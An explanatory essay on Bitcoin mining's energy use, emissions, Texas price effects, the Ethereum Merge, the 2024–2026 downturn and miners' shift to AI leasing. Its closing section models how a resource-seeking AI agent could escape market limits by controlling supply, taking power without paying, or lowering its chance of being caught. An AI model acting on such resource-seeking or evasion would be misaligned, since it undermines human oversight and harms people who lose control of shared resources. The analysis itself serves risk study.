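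Economists disagree about how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, and the estimated damage from mining changes in proportion to the figure used. At $50 a tonne, the damage averaged about 18 cents per dollar of the coin's price and never exceeded that price. At $150, it averaged about 52 cents and exceeded the price on 17% of days.

The spending ceiling provides a rough check on these estimates. If miners' electricity causes about half a kilogram of emissions per kilowatt-hour, damage at $100 a tonne comes to 5 cents per kWh, roughly what miners were paying for the power. Damage per dollar of coin should then be close to the share of revenue that miners spent on electricity. An average of 35 cents is believable, but the peak of $1.56 would mean that miners were spending about one and a half times their revenue on electricity. Jones and colleagues assumed that the machines' efficiency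 improved along a smooth curve, so they probably counted some old machines that miners had switched off after that month's halving.

By the same arithmetic, charging miners for the damage would roughly double the price of their power. In Semret's example, a doubling cuts the network's electricity use by more than a third, assuming miners everywhere pay the charge.

*Does Carbon Pricing Displace Crypto-Mining Emissions?* (2026) sets out what happens when they don't. A miner's profit in region *j* is

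$$\pi_j = R - e\,(p_j + \tau_j \kappa_j),$$

where *R* is revenue, *e* is the electricity used, *p* is its price, *τ* is the local carbon price and *κ* is the emissions per unit of electricity. *R* has no regional label because a machine earns the same number of coins in Germany as in Siberia. A carbon price in Germany makes Siberia look better without reducing the total that miners compete for.

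The paper tests this with daily data from 2019 to the start of 2026, checking whether power-plant emissions responded more strongly to Bitcoin's price on days when the European Union's carbon price was rising. They did in Russia, which has no general carbon price, but mostly on days when Russian emissions were growing slowly or falling. There was no reliable relationship within the EU, even though the carbon price rose about tenfold between 2017 and 2023.

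This is weak evidence that miners moved, because they wouldn't ship their machines to Russia over one day's carbon price. The paper's strongest Russian estimate (0.07) is also smaller than the corresponding European one (0.25), which the paper sets aside only because it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. China's ban is much better evidence that miners move when one country makes mining more expensive or illegal.

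### Surplus power in Texas

According to Physics Today (2024), miners respond that they help prevent blackouts by cutting their power use when demand peaks, in return for payment. Supporters add that miners buy wind and solar power that nobody else wants, which makes wind and solar farms more profitable to build.

Texas is the best place to test this. After China's ban it became the world's largest mining centre, and it has a lot of renewable power and an electricity price that changes every few minutes. Gill, Stinner and Tyrell (2026), in *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, distinguish two meanings of flexible demand. A mine can switch off in an emergency, or it can follow the daily cycle, running when power is plentiful and stopping when it is scarce. Only the second would help renewable energy much, since emergencies are rare.

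Gill and colleagues located the mines and compared wholesale prices at 649 points on the Texas grid from 2021 to 2024, before and after mines opened nearby. Miners chose counties with more renewable power and more hours of negative prices, when producers pay others to take their electricity. But after a mine opened, night-time prices in its county rose by $8.10 per MWh, or 19.9%. Daytime prices showed no reliable change.

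Negative prices were as common as before, and expensive night-time hours became more common. If miners had been using unwanted power, negative prices should have become rarer and the most expensive hours should have been unaffected. In strained hours at night, the extra cost of power near mines, compared with elsewhere, rose from $7.30 to $26.90 per MWh. The estimates leave out any price rise that affected the whole state, so the full effect may be larger. They hardly change if the data stop at the end of 2023, before most of the growth in AI data centres.

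Miners kept running because it was profitable. At the network's June 2024 load of 15.7 GW and a price of $65,000 a coin, they earned roughly $78 for every MWh they used. An owner with an average machine would therefore lose money by switching it off when electricity was below $78 per MWh. The average night-time price in these Texas counties before the mines opened was $40.50.

Above that level, miners do respond, and the rewards can be large. In August 2023, during a long heatwave, the mining company Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in credits for electricity it didn't use, more than three times the value of the 333 coins it mined that month. About three-quarters came from selling back power that it had bought in advance, and the rest from programmes that pay large users to be ready to cut their demand. (Riot's 700 MW mine at Rockdale isn't in the price estimates, because it was already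 running before the data begin.)

In these hours the market reply holds, because prices are high and the miner gives up electricity that is worth more to someone else. But switching off a mine only returns demand to what it would have been without the mine. The Congressional Research Service notes critics' objection that miners receive these payments when other customers' costs are highest.

Evidence from elsewhere in the country also points to fossil fuels. *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) located the 34 largest American mines of 2022 and estimated that 85% of the 32.3 TWh they used in a year came from fossil fuels, which also exposed other people to fine-particle air pollution. *Bitcoin and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Papp, Almond and Zhang, 2023) found that when Bitcoin's price rose by 10%, emissions from a coal-fired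 plant with a mine on site soon rose by about 7%.

### The survey that miners stopped

Gill and colleagues had to find the mines through company websites, news reports and financial filings because no public register exists. The US government had tried to collect this information. In February 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

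The range is wide because the EIA took Cambridge's lower and upper figures for the whole Bitcoin network and assumed that 38% of the mining was in the United States, the share from December 2021. That gave 25 to 91 TWh a year. As a check, the EIA identified 137 mines and found the maximum load of 101 of them, a total of 10.3 GW. At 80% of capacity, those 101 mines would use about 70 TWh a year.

To get better figures, the EIA had obtained emergency clearance in January for a survey of miners. Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued. They objected to the "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" of the request and argued that competitors could use the answers to work out how companies ran their operations. On 1 March a federal judge in Texas issued an order under which the EIA agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the data it had collected and follow the normal procedure,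 which includes time for public comment, before trying again.

The miners' procedural complaint was reasonable, since mining had been growing for years and it isn't obvious why the survey couldn't wait a few months for comments. The agreement left the EIA free to start again. But by April 2026, two years later, it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it had begun voluntary pilot studies of data centres in general.

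The missing data may even have hurt the industry's reputation. Gill and colleagues could confirm only 9.2 GW of operating mines at the end of 2024, less than the EIA had estimated for 2023, because companies had delayed, shrunk or never built projects they had announced. Still, the companies evidently preferred uncertainty to disclosure. Miners compete for every coin, but they shared an interest in avoiding the survey and acted together to stop it. Economic models of mining treat the rules as fixed, but in this case miners changed one. Without the survey, regulators also have less information for setting electricity rates or a pollution charge.

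### Ethereum removes the contest

Ethereum's developers had planned from its early days to replace proof of work with a system called proof of stake. They tested the new system on a parallel ledger from 2020 and, after several delays, switched on 15 September 2022 in what is known as the Merge. Under proof of stake, participants called validators deposit some of their coins instead of buying machines. The software picks a validator at random to add the next block, and someone who has deposited twice as much has twice the chance. Validators who cheat can lose their deposits. Validators have no reason to run extra computers, because doing so doesn't improve their odds.

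Participants still compete for the reward, but by tying up money instead of burning electricity. If the network pays validators $1 billion a year and people are satisfied with a 4% return, they will add deposits until the total reaches $25 billion. The value of the reward still limits what people will give up to get it, but they give up almost no physical resources.

Before the switch, Ethereum's miners used about 2.4 GW, or 21 TWh a year. Neumueller, in *Ethereum After the Merge*, puts its consumption in 2026 at 7.87 GWh a year, a steady load of 0.90 MW and a fall of more than 99.9%. Researchers measured the power draw of typical computers at the wall socket, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). A home set-up used 18 watts and a professional one 152. They combined these measurements with data on where 8,522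 computers in the network were running and got an average of about 105 watts each. The count includes only computers that the researchers could detect, but even if they missed nine out of ten, the fall would still be over 99%. Consumption stayed low while the total value of deposits grew considerably.

George and colleagues estimate that American electricity use fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW when Ethereum switched protocol. That drop is far too large to be explained by the switch alone, because Ethereum's miners worldwide had been using only about 2.4 GW. Something else, perhaps the change of season in mid-September, must account for most of it.

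Miners who lost their income from Ethereum still owned their graphics cards. They couldn't use them profitably for Bitcoin, but they could still mine several smaller coins, which were worth far less. Suppose Ethereum had paid its miners $20 million a day and all the smaller coins together had paid $1 million. Ethereum would have had about twenty times as many cards, and if they had all moved to the smaller coins, each would have earned about a twentieth of what it did before. If electricity had previously taken half of a card's earnings, the smaller coins could have supported only twice as many cards as they already had, so about 19 out of 20 of Ethereum's cards could not have run at a profit.

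At first, more of Ethereum's miners than that moved to other coins. The hash rates of Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo jumped just after the switch, and George and colleagues estimate that this cancelled about 30% of the energy saved. Some owners probably ran their cards at a loss for a while, hoping that one of these coins would rise in price. After China's ban, other miners could collect the rewards that Chinese miners left behind, but Ethereum's miners had to compete for rewards on other coins that were no bigger than before.

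Ethereum's developers and users chose this change knowing that it would put the miners out of business. Market pressure didn't force it, since the miners paid for the electricity and had been making money. The new rule gives the most influence to whoever owns the most coins, which some of Bitcoin's supporters consider too great a drawback. In 2023 Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned for Bitcoin to make the same switch. Large holders of the coin opposed it, and the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, replied that the network needs the energy for its security.

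## 2024 to 2026: record power use, a price fall and a higher bidder

On 19 April 2024 the number of new bitcoins per block halved from 6.25 to 3.125. Bitcoin closed that day at about $63,844, according to the Congressional Research Service, so miners' income from new coins dropped from about $57 million a day to $29 million. Yet by December 2025 miners were using more electricity than before the halving. In 2026 bitcoin's price fell a lot, while companies that wanted electricity for AI offered to pay more for miners' sites than many of those sites could earn from mining.

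### Growth after the halving

Cambridge Judge Business School's index put mining's electricity use at 180 TWh a year in March 2024, just before the halving, and at 137 TWh at the end of June. By the end of December it had risen to 183 TWh. The latest figure, about 190 TWh for December 2025, comes from TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, which reports a talk by Cambridge's Alexander Neumueller. It is a preliminary estimate from the survey for the second edition of the Cambridge mining report, which Neumueller expected later in 2026.

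The headline's 38% increase is measured from June 2024, when many miners had just switched off machines because of the halving. From March 2024, the increase is under 6%.

Even these comparisons are rough, because the index and the survey measure slightly different things. Their estimates for June 2024 were close (137 and 138 TWh), partly because two differences happened to offset each other. Surveyed miners reported less efficient machines than the index assumed (28.2 J/TH against 25.3), but the index included an extra 10% for cooling and other overheads, which the survey estimate leaves out. With the same 10%, the survey estimate would have been 152 TWh. If the December 2025 figure also leaves out overheads, the network was using about 209 TWh a year, and its consumption grew by about 14% during 2025 instead of 4%.

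The recovery in 2024 followed the coin's price, which rose 46% from the day of the halving to $93,390 at the end of the year. Miners track their income with the hashprice, the daily revenue from one unit of hash rate. At the end of 2024 it was $54.30 per PH/s (a thousandth of an EH/s). The most efficient machine on sale needed 12 J/TH, so 1 PH/s from these machines drew 12 kilowatts and used 0.288 MWh a day. At the survey's median power price of $45 per MWh, that electricity cost $13 a day, which left $41 a day towards the price of the machines.

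Many miners had already planned to expand before the price rose. In mid-2024, the median firm in the survey expected a coin price of $80,500 and a hash rate of 750 EH/s by the end of the year. The actual year-end hash rate was 796 EH/s, up from 559 EH/s in June. Nearly half of the firms rated a lack of sites as a high or higher constraint on their growth, and almost as many gave that rating to late or scarce machines.

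Better hardware slowed the growth in electricity use. Between June 2024 and late 2025 the hash rate roughly doubled, while Cambridge's totals imply that the average energy per guess fell by a little under a third, to between 19 and 20 J/TH. Making twice as many guesses with 69% of the energy each accounts for the 38% increase in electricity use.

TheEnergyMag reports that mining's total emissions rose by about a fifth in 18 months, from about 40 to 48 million tonnes a year, while electricity use grew faster. Low-carbon sources rose from 52.4% to 59.4% of the surveyed miners' power, and hydropower overtook natural gas as the largest source. Some of this change may be because the survey included more miners in countries with a lot of hydropower, such as Ethiopia.

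### From the October 2025 record to November 2026

Bitcoin's mining difficulty reached a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025, according to EconoTimes. At ten minutes a block, that corresponds to a hash rate of about 1,116 EH/s. Bitcoin had sold for more than $120,000 earlier that month, but by 5 March 2026 the price had fallen to $70,995. In mid-June the difficulty was 20% below the record, at 124.93 trillion, which corresponds to 894 EH/s.

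*Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) ranks this as the third-deepest decline since miners started using ASICs. Listed mining companies sold more than 32,000 coins in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Difficulty fell less than the coin's price did, and it partly recovered. By 29 October 2026 the coin was back above $81,000 and difficulty was within 5% of its record.

Then the price fell again. The table shows the difficulty reset of 29 October, before this fall, and the two after it, with coin prices from BTC Mining Markets. Each row gives the hash rate at which blocks would take ten minutes. The hashprice includes fees and is calculated from the coin price and the new difficulty.

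| Reset in 2026 | Difficulty | Matching hash rate | Coin price | Hashprice (per PH/s per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 148.36 trillion | 1,062 EH/s | $81,287 | $34.70 |
| 14 November | 134.82 trillion | 965 EH/s | $64,115 | $30.10 |
| 27 November | 145.09 trillion | 1,039 EH/s | $59,864 | $26.10 |

The coin's price fell 21% between the first two resets, which pushed the hashprice down to about $27.40. Some miners switched off, so blocks took 11 minutes on average, and the software cut the difficulty by 9.13%. Each guess then earned about 10% more coins, as NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) calculates. That lifted the hashprice to $30.10, and the hash rate rose over the next two weeks even though the coin's price kept falling. The simplest explanation is that many owners had machines that lost money at $27 and made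 money at $30. Chance typically changes the time for 2,016 blocks by only about 2%, so it can't account for all of the rise.

When those machines came back, difficulty rose 7.61% and removed most of the relief. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) put the network's seven-day average hash rate at 1,033 EH/s. That was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual decline since China's ban.

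### Why miners kept running

Between the end of 2024 and 27 November 2026, miners' revenue fell 37%, from about $43 million to $27 million a day, while the hash rate rose 30%. There is no published estimate of the average machine's efficiency in November 2026 that would settle how much power the network was using. If machines still averaged about 20 J/TH, it was using about 182 TWh a year, almost exactly as much as at the end of 2024.

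The Congressional Research Service describes a linear US Department of Energy model in which each $1,000 increase in the coin's price goes with an extra 0.58 TWh of mining electricity use in the United States. Read as an annual rate, that fits the second half of 2024 well. The model predicts 17 TWh of American growth, which equals 38% of the worldwide increase, the American share assumed in Cambridge's index. The match is weak confirmation, because the model uses that index too. For the price fall from $93,390 to $59,864, the model predicts that American miners would use 19 TWh less, which is unlikely given that worldwide use was roughly flat.

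Electricity use falls less than revenue because an owner who has already paid for a machine compares its earnings only with the cost of running it. Machines that need 25 J/TH use 0.6 MWh a day per PH/s, which costs $27 at $45 per MWh. At the end of 2024, each PH/s earned $54.30 a day and left the owner $27.30. On 23 November 2026, when the hashprice was $29.36, it left $2.36. Revenue had fallen by 46% and the margin by 91%, but the machines were using as much electricity as before. They would have started losing money only after the reset of 27 November, when the hashprice was about $26.10.

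Even then, the owner may sell the machine rather than scrap it. A buyer who pays $30 per MWh for power would spend $18 a day to run it and keep about $8. The chip can only mine, so the first owner has no better use for it and almost any price is worth accepting. In Cambridge Judge Business School's survey, 76% of the firms that answered a question about old equipment said they repurposed, sold or donated it. Miners expected to retire 11% of the network's hash rate in the second half of 2024, but to scrap only about an eighth of that. By the survey report's calculation, a 30 J/TH machine, among the best available in 2020, could have covered its power costs at $50 per MWh throughout the next five years, despite two halvings.

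By November 2026 that was no longer true. The same machine cost $36 a day to run per PH/s and earned less than $30. With power at $45 per MWh, a machine worth running could use up to about 50 J/TH at the end of 2024, but only 24 J/TH after the last reset. A miner that paid the median power price and still had an average fleet from June 2024 was losing money. Further falls in the coin's price would therefore probably reduce electricity use more sharply than the earlier ones did.

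### How close miners came to the ceiling

Economists' free-entry models imply that miners can't keep spending more than their rewards are worth. The table below compares miners' estimated power bill with their revenue on three dates. It uses the survey's median electricity price of $45 per MWh and its all-in figure of $55.50, which adds other cash costs such as staff and maintenance but not machine purchases.

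| Date | Electricity use per year | Revenue per day | Power bill per day | Power and other cash costs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 138 TWh | $28.7 million | $17.0 million (59%) | $21.0 million (73%) |
| December 2024 | 183 TWh | $43.2 million | $22.6 million (52%) | $27.8 million (64%) |
| 27 November 2026 | 182 TWh | $27.1 million | $22.4 million (83%) | $27.7 million (102%) |

The June 2024 row uses 450 coins times the price on the day of the halving and excludes fees. The December 2024 row uses the hashprice times the hash rate. The November 2026 row assumes an average of 20 J/TH and 2024 power prices.

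In December 2025, miners were using power at a rate of 190 TWh a year, which cost them about $23 million a day. Selling 450 coins a day would cover that bill at any price above $52,000 a coin, and would also cover their other cash costs at any price above $64,000. The coin was still worth about $71,000 the following March, so miners as a group could pay their running costs.

The rows are not equally strong tests of the ceiling. The December 2024 estimate comes from Cambridge's index, which assumes that miners run only profitable machines, so its estimates could hardly exceed the ceiling. The June 2024 estimate is better evidence because firms reported their own machines and power costs. The November 2026 row depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. At 18 J/TH instead of 20, the power bill would be 74% of revenue and all cash costs would be 92%. A check that depends less on assumptions about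 the machines is to suppose that every miner uses the best model on sale in 2024, which needed 12 J/TH. The power bill would then be about $13.5 million a day, half of revenue, so the hash rate doesn't contradict the ceiling.

Miners' finances look worse once hardware is counted. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin's Chart Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Electricity at 46%* (2026) reports a cost table that Buterin shared in October. If electricity is 46% of the full cost of mining, a miner breaks even only when the power bill is at most 46% of revenue. On that basis, miners fell slightly short of breaking even in December 2024 and far short in November 2026. The 46% can't apply to every miner, since many bought their machines second-hand or recovered the cost years ago. But miners who bought new equipment near the peak are probably losing much of what they paid.

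Losses like these would contradict the ceiling only if they lasted for years while investors kept funding more mining. So far, the hash rate is lower than it was a year ago, and several of the largest mining companies are investing elsewhere.

### What AI companies pay for the same power

Miners own or rent something that AI companies need, which is land with a large electricity connection. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* compared what a megawatt-hour earned in different uses in September 2026:

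| Use of the electricity | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining with an Antminer S21 Pro | $113 |
| Bitcoin mining with an Antminer S23 Hyd, Bitmain's latest generation | $179 |
| Leasing powered space to an AI company (median) | $175 |
| Selling AI computing as a cloud service (median) | $941 |

The last figure is the least comparable with the others because a cloud company has to buy the AI chips and networking equipment. It also bears the loss if customers don't come or the chips become outdated. Bitdeer earned the most per megawatt-hour of the companies in the comparison, about $1,213, but its AI cloud business cost more to run than it brought in.

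Leasing is closer to mining, because the tenant brings the computers. The landlord's income is more predictable than a miner's, since contracts often run for years and may require the tenant to pay for electricity. If the tenant pays for electricity, the landlord keeps most of the $175, while a miner with the newest machines has to pay for power out of its $179.

Mining revenue per MWh has since fallen. The S21 Pro uses 15 J/TH, so earning $113 per MWh implies a hashprice of about $41. At the 23 November hashprice, it would have earned about $82 per MWh, and the S23 Hyd about $129. For a 100 MW site running all year, the gap between leasing and mining with an S21 Pro had grown from about $54 million to $82 million.

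Mining Zcash, a smaller cryptocurrency, looked better than either at $586 per MWh, but it had paid over $700 just over a week earlier. High revenue on a small network also attracts new miners, who must split limited rewards, as Ethereum's former miners found in 2022. Rent from an AI tenant, by contrast, doesn't fall because another miner signs a lease elsewhere, at least until there is more space than tenants want.

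The main obstacle to conversion is its cost. Mining machines can run in simple buildings and stop when power is expensive. AI servers need better cooling and networking and far more reliable power, and a mine may lack a fibre connection or enough water. Fourteen listed companies in TheEnergyMag's comparison spent $18.6 billion in one quarter. The six infrastructure providers that already earned regular income from AI or similar computing together spent nearly 15 times their revenue for that quarter. This ratio exaggerates the burden because companies build before they collect rent, but a miner still needs a lender or a tenant with good credit to get through that period.

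Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had allocated any power to AI or similar computing, according to TheEnergyMag. Of the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring it and 10% definitely weren't. Respondents named capital spending as the largest obstacle, ahead of wanting to stay focused on mining.

The large listed companies have gone further. Hut 8 has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. Core Scientific plans to end its own mining by 31 December 2026, and Keel Infrastructure stopped mining at its American sites in the second quarter, EconoTimes reports. Investors have encouraged the change. Early in 2026 a group of mining shares gained 56% while bitcoin lost 17%.

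### How much of the contraction was due to AI

In 2026, miners faced a price fall and a higher bidder for power at the same time. The drop in hash rate alone can't show which mattered more, but comparing companies helps. In the first half of the year, the listed miners that TheEnergyMag follows lost 56 EH/s, or 15% of their hash rate, while the whole network lost 10%. These figures imply that the remaining miners lost only about 7%.

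The listed companies declined more steeply than the rest, which suggests that some of them gave up mining that still covered its running costs to use the power for AI. If the coin's price had been the only cause, they should probably have declined less than the rest, because larger firms in the 2024 survey tended to have more efficient machines.

But AI was not the main cause. Even if the listed miners had switched off all 56 EH/s to make room for AI, that would explain only about half of the network's decline. At 20 J/TH, the shutdown would have freed about 1.1 GW. Some of those machines may also have gone to other miners and kept running. When the coin's price recovered in the autumn, most of the hash rate did too, which wouldn't have been possible if AI companies had taken over a large part of the industry's power.

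A lease offer matters even to a miner that turns it down, because mining then costs the company the rent it gives up. A company that buys power at $45 per MWh and earns $82 from mining seems to make a good profit, but it would be giving up more if a tenant would pay $175 for the same connection. If converting the site cost nothing, the company would close the mine at once, as the argument that markets limit resource acquisition predicts. In practice, the cost of rebuilding has so far kept most of this lower-value mining running.

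### Where the electricity went

AI companies are taking this power to use it. The IEA estimated in 2026 that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That increase of about 70 TWh is twice the roughly 33 TWh by which mining's annual use fell between December 2025 and its low point in June 2026. AI-focused data centres' consumption grew by 50%. The IEA expects it to triple by 2030, when all data centres together would use about 950 TWh, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

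An earlier estimate suggested that AI would overtake Bitcoin mining in electricity use by the end of 2025. Jacobs, in *AI could soon consume more electricity than Bitcoin mining and entire countries*, attributes it to Alex de Vries-Gao, who as Alex de Vries had produced the Bitcoin estimate behind Newsweek's 2017 forecast. De Vries-Gao estimated how many AI chips the manufacturer TSMC could package and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws. Hardware made in 2023 and 2024 could need between 5.3 and 9.4 GW, and because TSMC planned to double its capacity again, the total could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025. That would have been close to mining's use in December 2025, which Cambridge put at about 21.7 GW. But 23 GW is the top of the projection, and AI companies publish too little about their electricity use for anyone to check it directly.

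Cambridge's estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use rose from 95.5 TWh in 2022 to about 190 TWh in 2025. *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 2026) is therefore out of date in putting it at about 138 TWh a year, a figure it says has "barely moved in years". Its claim that nothing caps AI's growth is also too strong for the next few years. According to the IEA, shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips make the fastest growth scenarios less likely, and the memory shortage should last until at least the end of 2027. Data-centre investment has also outgrown what companies can pay for themselves, so it depends on lenders and shareholders staying confident.

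None of these limits works through a high price for electricity. A doubling of the power price from $45 to $90 per MWh would make mining with an S21 Pro unprofitable at the November hashprice. For an AI cloud company that earns $941, the extra $45 is less than 5% of revenue. More efficient technology hasn't held back consumption either. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, while people have taken up new uses that need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. (AI's income also isn't a fixed number of coins to divide, so there is no equivalent of the ceiling on miners' revenue.)

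Texas has the clearest record of who is seeking new power supplies. Its grid operator was tracking requests from large users for 63 GW in 2024 and about 226 GW by December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Data centres accounted for 73% of the later total, about 165 GW, and miners for 9%, about 20 GW, which was nearly as much as the whole Bitcoin network was using. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the requests show that miners still wanted to expand, even though AI companies were seeking more power.

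Market competition therefore limited one buyer's use of electricity without limiting the total. Mining levelled off because miners had less money, and to a smaller extent because others could pay more. Under a cap on physical quantity, miners' own demand would have made power too expensive even while the coin kept its value. Both causes of the levelling off could reverse. If the coin's price doubled from its level on 27 November, an S23 Hyd would earn about $229 per MWh until the difficulty caught up, and leasing its site to an AI company at $175 would no longer look like the better deal.

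## What the mining record implies for AI that seeks resources

Market competition limited what Bitcoin miners spent because four conditions mostly held. Miners had to pay for any additional power or machines. They competed for a fixed number of coins, however much computing power they used. Anyone could start mining, so newcomers drove down high profits before one firm could use those profits to take over the industry. And the owners of power and land could refuse to deal with miners, as Plattsburgh did when it stopped approving new mines.

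All four conditions had exceptions in mining. Botnet operators mined with other people's electricity, the coin's rising price multiplied the value of the reward, three manufacturers supplied nearly all the machines, and households near a mine paid higher bills whether or not they wanted the miners there. There might be far more exceptions for an AI system that seeks resources, so it is useful to work out what each condition contributes.

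### A model of when an agent stops

Suppose the resource is electricity, which an agent takes until the next unit would cost it more than the unit is worth, and the price in dollars per MWh is

$$p = 40 + 0.2X,$$

where *X* is the amount that the agent and any rivals use, in TWh a year. The first units cost $40, and the price rises by 20 cents with every extra TWh. The numbers are illustrative, and miners' real effect on power prices has been mostly local. This table shows where consumption stops under different conditions.

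| Situation | Where consumption stops |
|---|---|
| Rivals share a fixed prize of $6 billion a year | 100 TWh |
| Rivals share a fixed prize of $16 billion a year | 200 TWh |
| Every MWh produces output worth $100 | 300 TWh |
| Output per MWh is worth less as use grows | 200 TWh |
| Output per MWh gains value as fast as the price rises | Nowhere |
| One buyer faces no rivals, and output is worth $100 per MWh | 150 TWh |
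| A thief faces a $50 billion penalty | 250 TWh |
| The same thief is half as likely to get caught | 750 TWh |

Miners compete for a fixed prize. If the prize is $6 billion and miners use 100 TWh, each MWh earns $60. If electricity also costs $60 per MWh, free entry leaves miners no profit to fund expansion. With a prize of $16 billion, expansion stops at 200 TWh, where each MWh earns and costs $80. At a constant price of $40 per MWh, the same prize would have supported 400 TWh, so rising electricity prices halve energy use in this example. The mining record shows little sign of such a strong effect.

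### When output grows with resources

Now suppose that each MWh produces something worth $100 to customers, after subtracting the cost of the machines, and that one firm's sales don't reduce another's. Firms keep expanding until the price of power reaches $100, at 300 TWh. At 100 TWh, they make a profit of $40 on each MWh, or $4 billion a year, which they can invest in more capacity or in power plants. If the new plants halve the rate at which the price rises, firms stop expanding at 600 TWh instead of 300.

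AI companies are closest to this case. Data-centre owners sell computing, and they can sell more of it if they have more power. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects the figure to rise 75% in 2026. That increase would bring it to more than $700 billion, about 70 times what Bitcoin miners together earn in a year at November's prices. Major AI providers reported that their revenue had grown fivefold in a year and their active users threefold.

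AI companies depend on outside investors as well as on what they earn from AI. If investors lose confidence, spending could fall long before electricity becomes too expensive.

A more lasting limit could come from diminishing returns. Customers presumably pay for the most valuable uses first, so later uses earn less. If the value of output starts at $100 per MWh and falls by 10 cents with each additional TWh, firms stop at 200 TWh instead of 300. AI companies may also come to compete for a limited pool of customers' money, so that one company's extra sales reduce another's, as in mining.

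There is little sign of diminishing returns so far. The fivefold rise in revenue, combined with the 50% growth in AI-focused data centres' electricity use in 2025, would mean that revenue per MWh more than tripled. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, and revenue often grows quickly from a small base, so this is evidence only about the early stage of growth.

Better efficiency leaves electricity use roughly unchanged in mining, but in the model it can raise an AI company's use. A company that gets twice as much saleable work from each MWh, and can still charge the same price for it, earns $200 per MWh, and the stopping point rises to 800 TWh. If competition halves the price, the stopping point goes back to 300 TWh.

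Shortages of chips and grid connections stop firms sooner, but they also give firms a reason to find ways around them. If grid connections limited the industry to 120 TWh in the model, each MWh would cost $64 and produce $100 of output, so firms would pay up to $36 more per MWh for power from another source. Something like this is happening in the United States, where developers are building gas-fired plants next to their data centres, although the IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Buyers worldwide ordered 70% more gas turbines in 2025 than in 2024, which has made turbines scarce too. The IEA says growth after 2030 could exceed its forecast if investment relieves the shortages. Miners faced similar shortages of chips in 2013 and of places to plug in machines in 2021, and both ended when suppliers caught up.

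### A buyer that controls supply

A very large buyer may take less than many small ones would. A market's only buyer, which economists call a monopsonist, knows that buying more raises the price of everything it buys. In the model, the price is $70 per MWh when the buyer uses 150 TWh. One more TWh would cost $70 million and add 20 cents to the price of each of the other 150 million MWh, which is another $30 million. The total of $100 million equals the value of the extra output, so the buyer stops there. It uses half as much power as competing firms would and makes a profit of $4.5 billion a year.

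This restraint works only if the buyer has to buy its power. If it owns the power plants, an extra MWh costs it only the expense of generation plus whatever another customer would have paid. A company that wants money will still sell to a household that offers more than the power is worth to the company. But an agent that has no use for money loses nothing it cares about by cutting the household off. People then depend on the agent for power and can no longer limit its consumption by refusing to sell to it.

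No AI company is near this position in electricity as a whole. The IEA found that investors don't expect AI to lift the energy sector in general, because AI's demand is too small. Control over a narrower input is easier to imagine. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. A few buyers with that much money could take most of the supply of a scarce part, such as the memory in AI chips.

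### When the agent doesn't pay

A thief ignores the price of power, and weighs the value of taking more against the risk of punishment. Suppose output is again worth $100 per MWh, and the thief's chance of getting caught in a year is *X*/1,000, so that taking 100 TWh carries a 10% risk. If caught, the thief loses what it made and pays a penalty *F*. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

$$100X\left(1-\frac{X}{1000}\right) - F\,\frac{X}{1000}.$$

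With a penalty of $50 billion, the thief does best by taking 250 TWh and accepting a 25% risk. With a penalty of $100 billion, stealing doesn't pay at all. But if the thief finds a way to halve its chance of getting caught, the $50 billion penalty no longer holds it to 250 TWh, and it takes 750. (Nobody steals electricity on this scale. A gang that takes 250 MWh and risks a $50,000 fine faces the same arithmetic.)

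This formula doesn't include the price of power. A shortage that doubles the price makes paying customers cut back but doesn't stop the thief. The penalty also works only on an agent that wants to avoid it. A fine won't deter a system that doesn't value money, and software can't be imprisoned. Developers can shut a system down or retrain it, but this deters the system only if it understands the threat and cares about the consequences.

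### Mining on other people's computers

People have mined on hijacked computers almost since Bitcoin began, a practice known as cryptojacking. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined about 4.5 million malicious programs from 2007 to 2019 and found 1.2 million connected with mining. By matching the accounts into which the programs paid their coins, they grouped them into campaigns and estimated earnings. The campaigns they could follow had mined over 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million. (Monero is a smaller cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom.)

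That is a large share of one currency but small next to legitimate mining. Bitcoin's miners earned $58 million in about two days in December 2017. The estimate leaves out mining pools that don't publish payments and mining in web browsers, so the true total was higher. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) put the main browser service, Coinhive, at about 1.18% of Monero's mining power.

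Competition protected Bitcoin from these thieves, even though they paid nothing for electricity. Specialised chips raised the mining difficulty so far that an ordinary computer now earns almost nothing. At the hashprice of 27 November 2026, a million hijacked machines with the early processor that O'Dwyer and Malone measured would earn about 49 cents a day in total. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found less than $5,000 of earnings in the Bitcoin pools they could check. This partly answers gridecon's worry in 2010 that falling profits would never drive out someone with a botnet. But the thieves moved to Monero, whose designers had made specialised chips inefficient so that people could mine at home.

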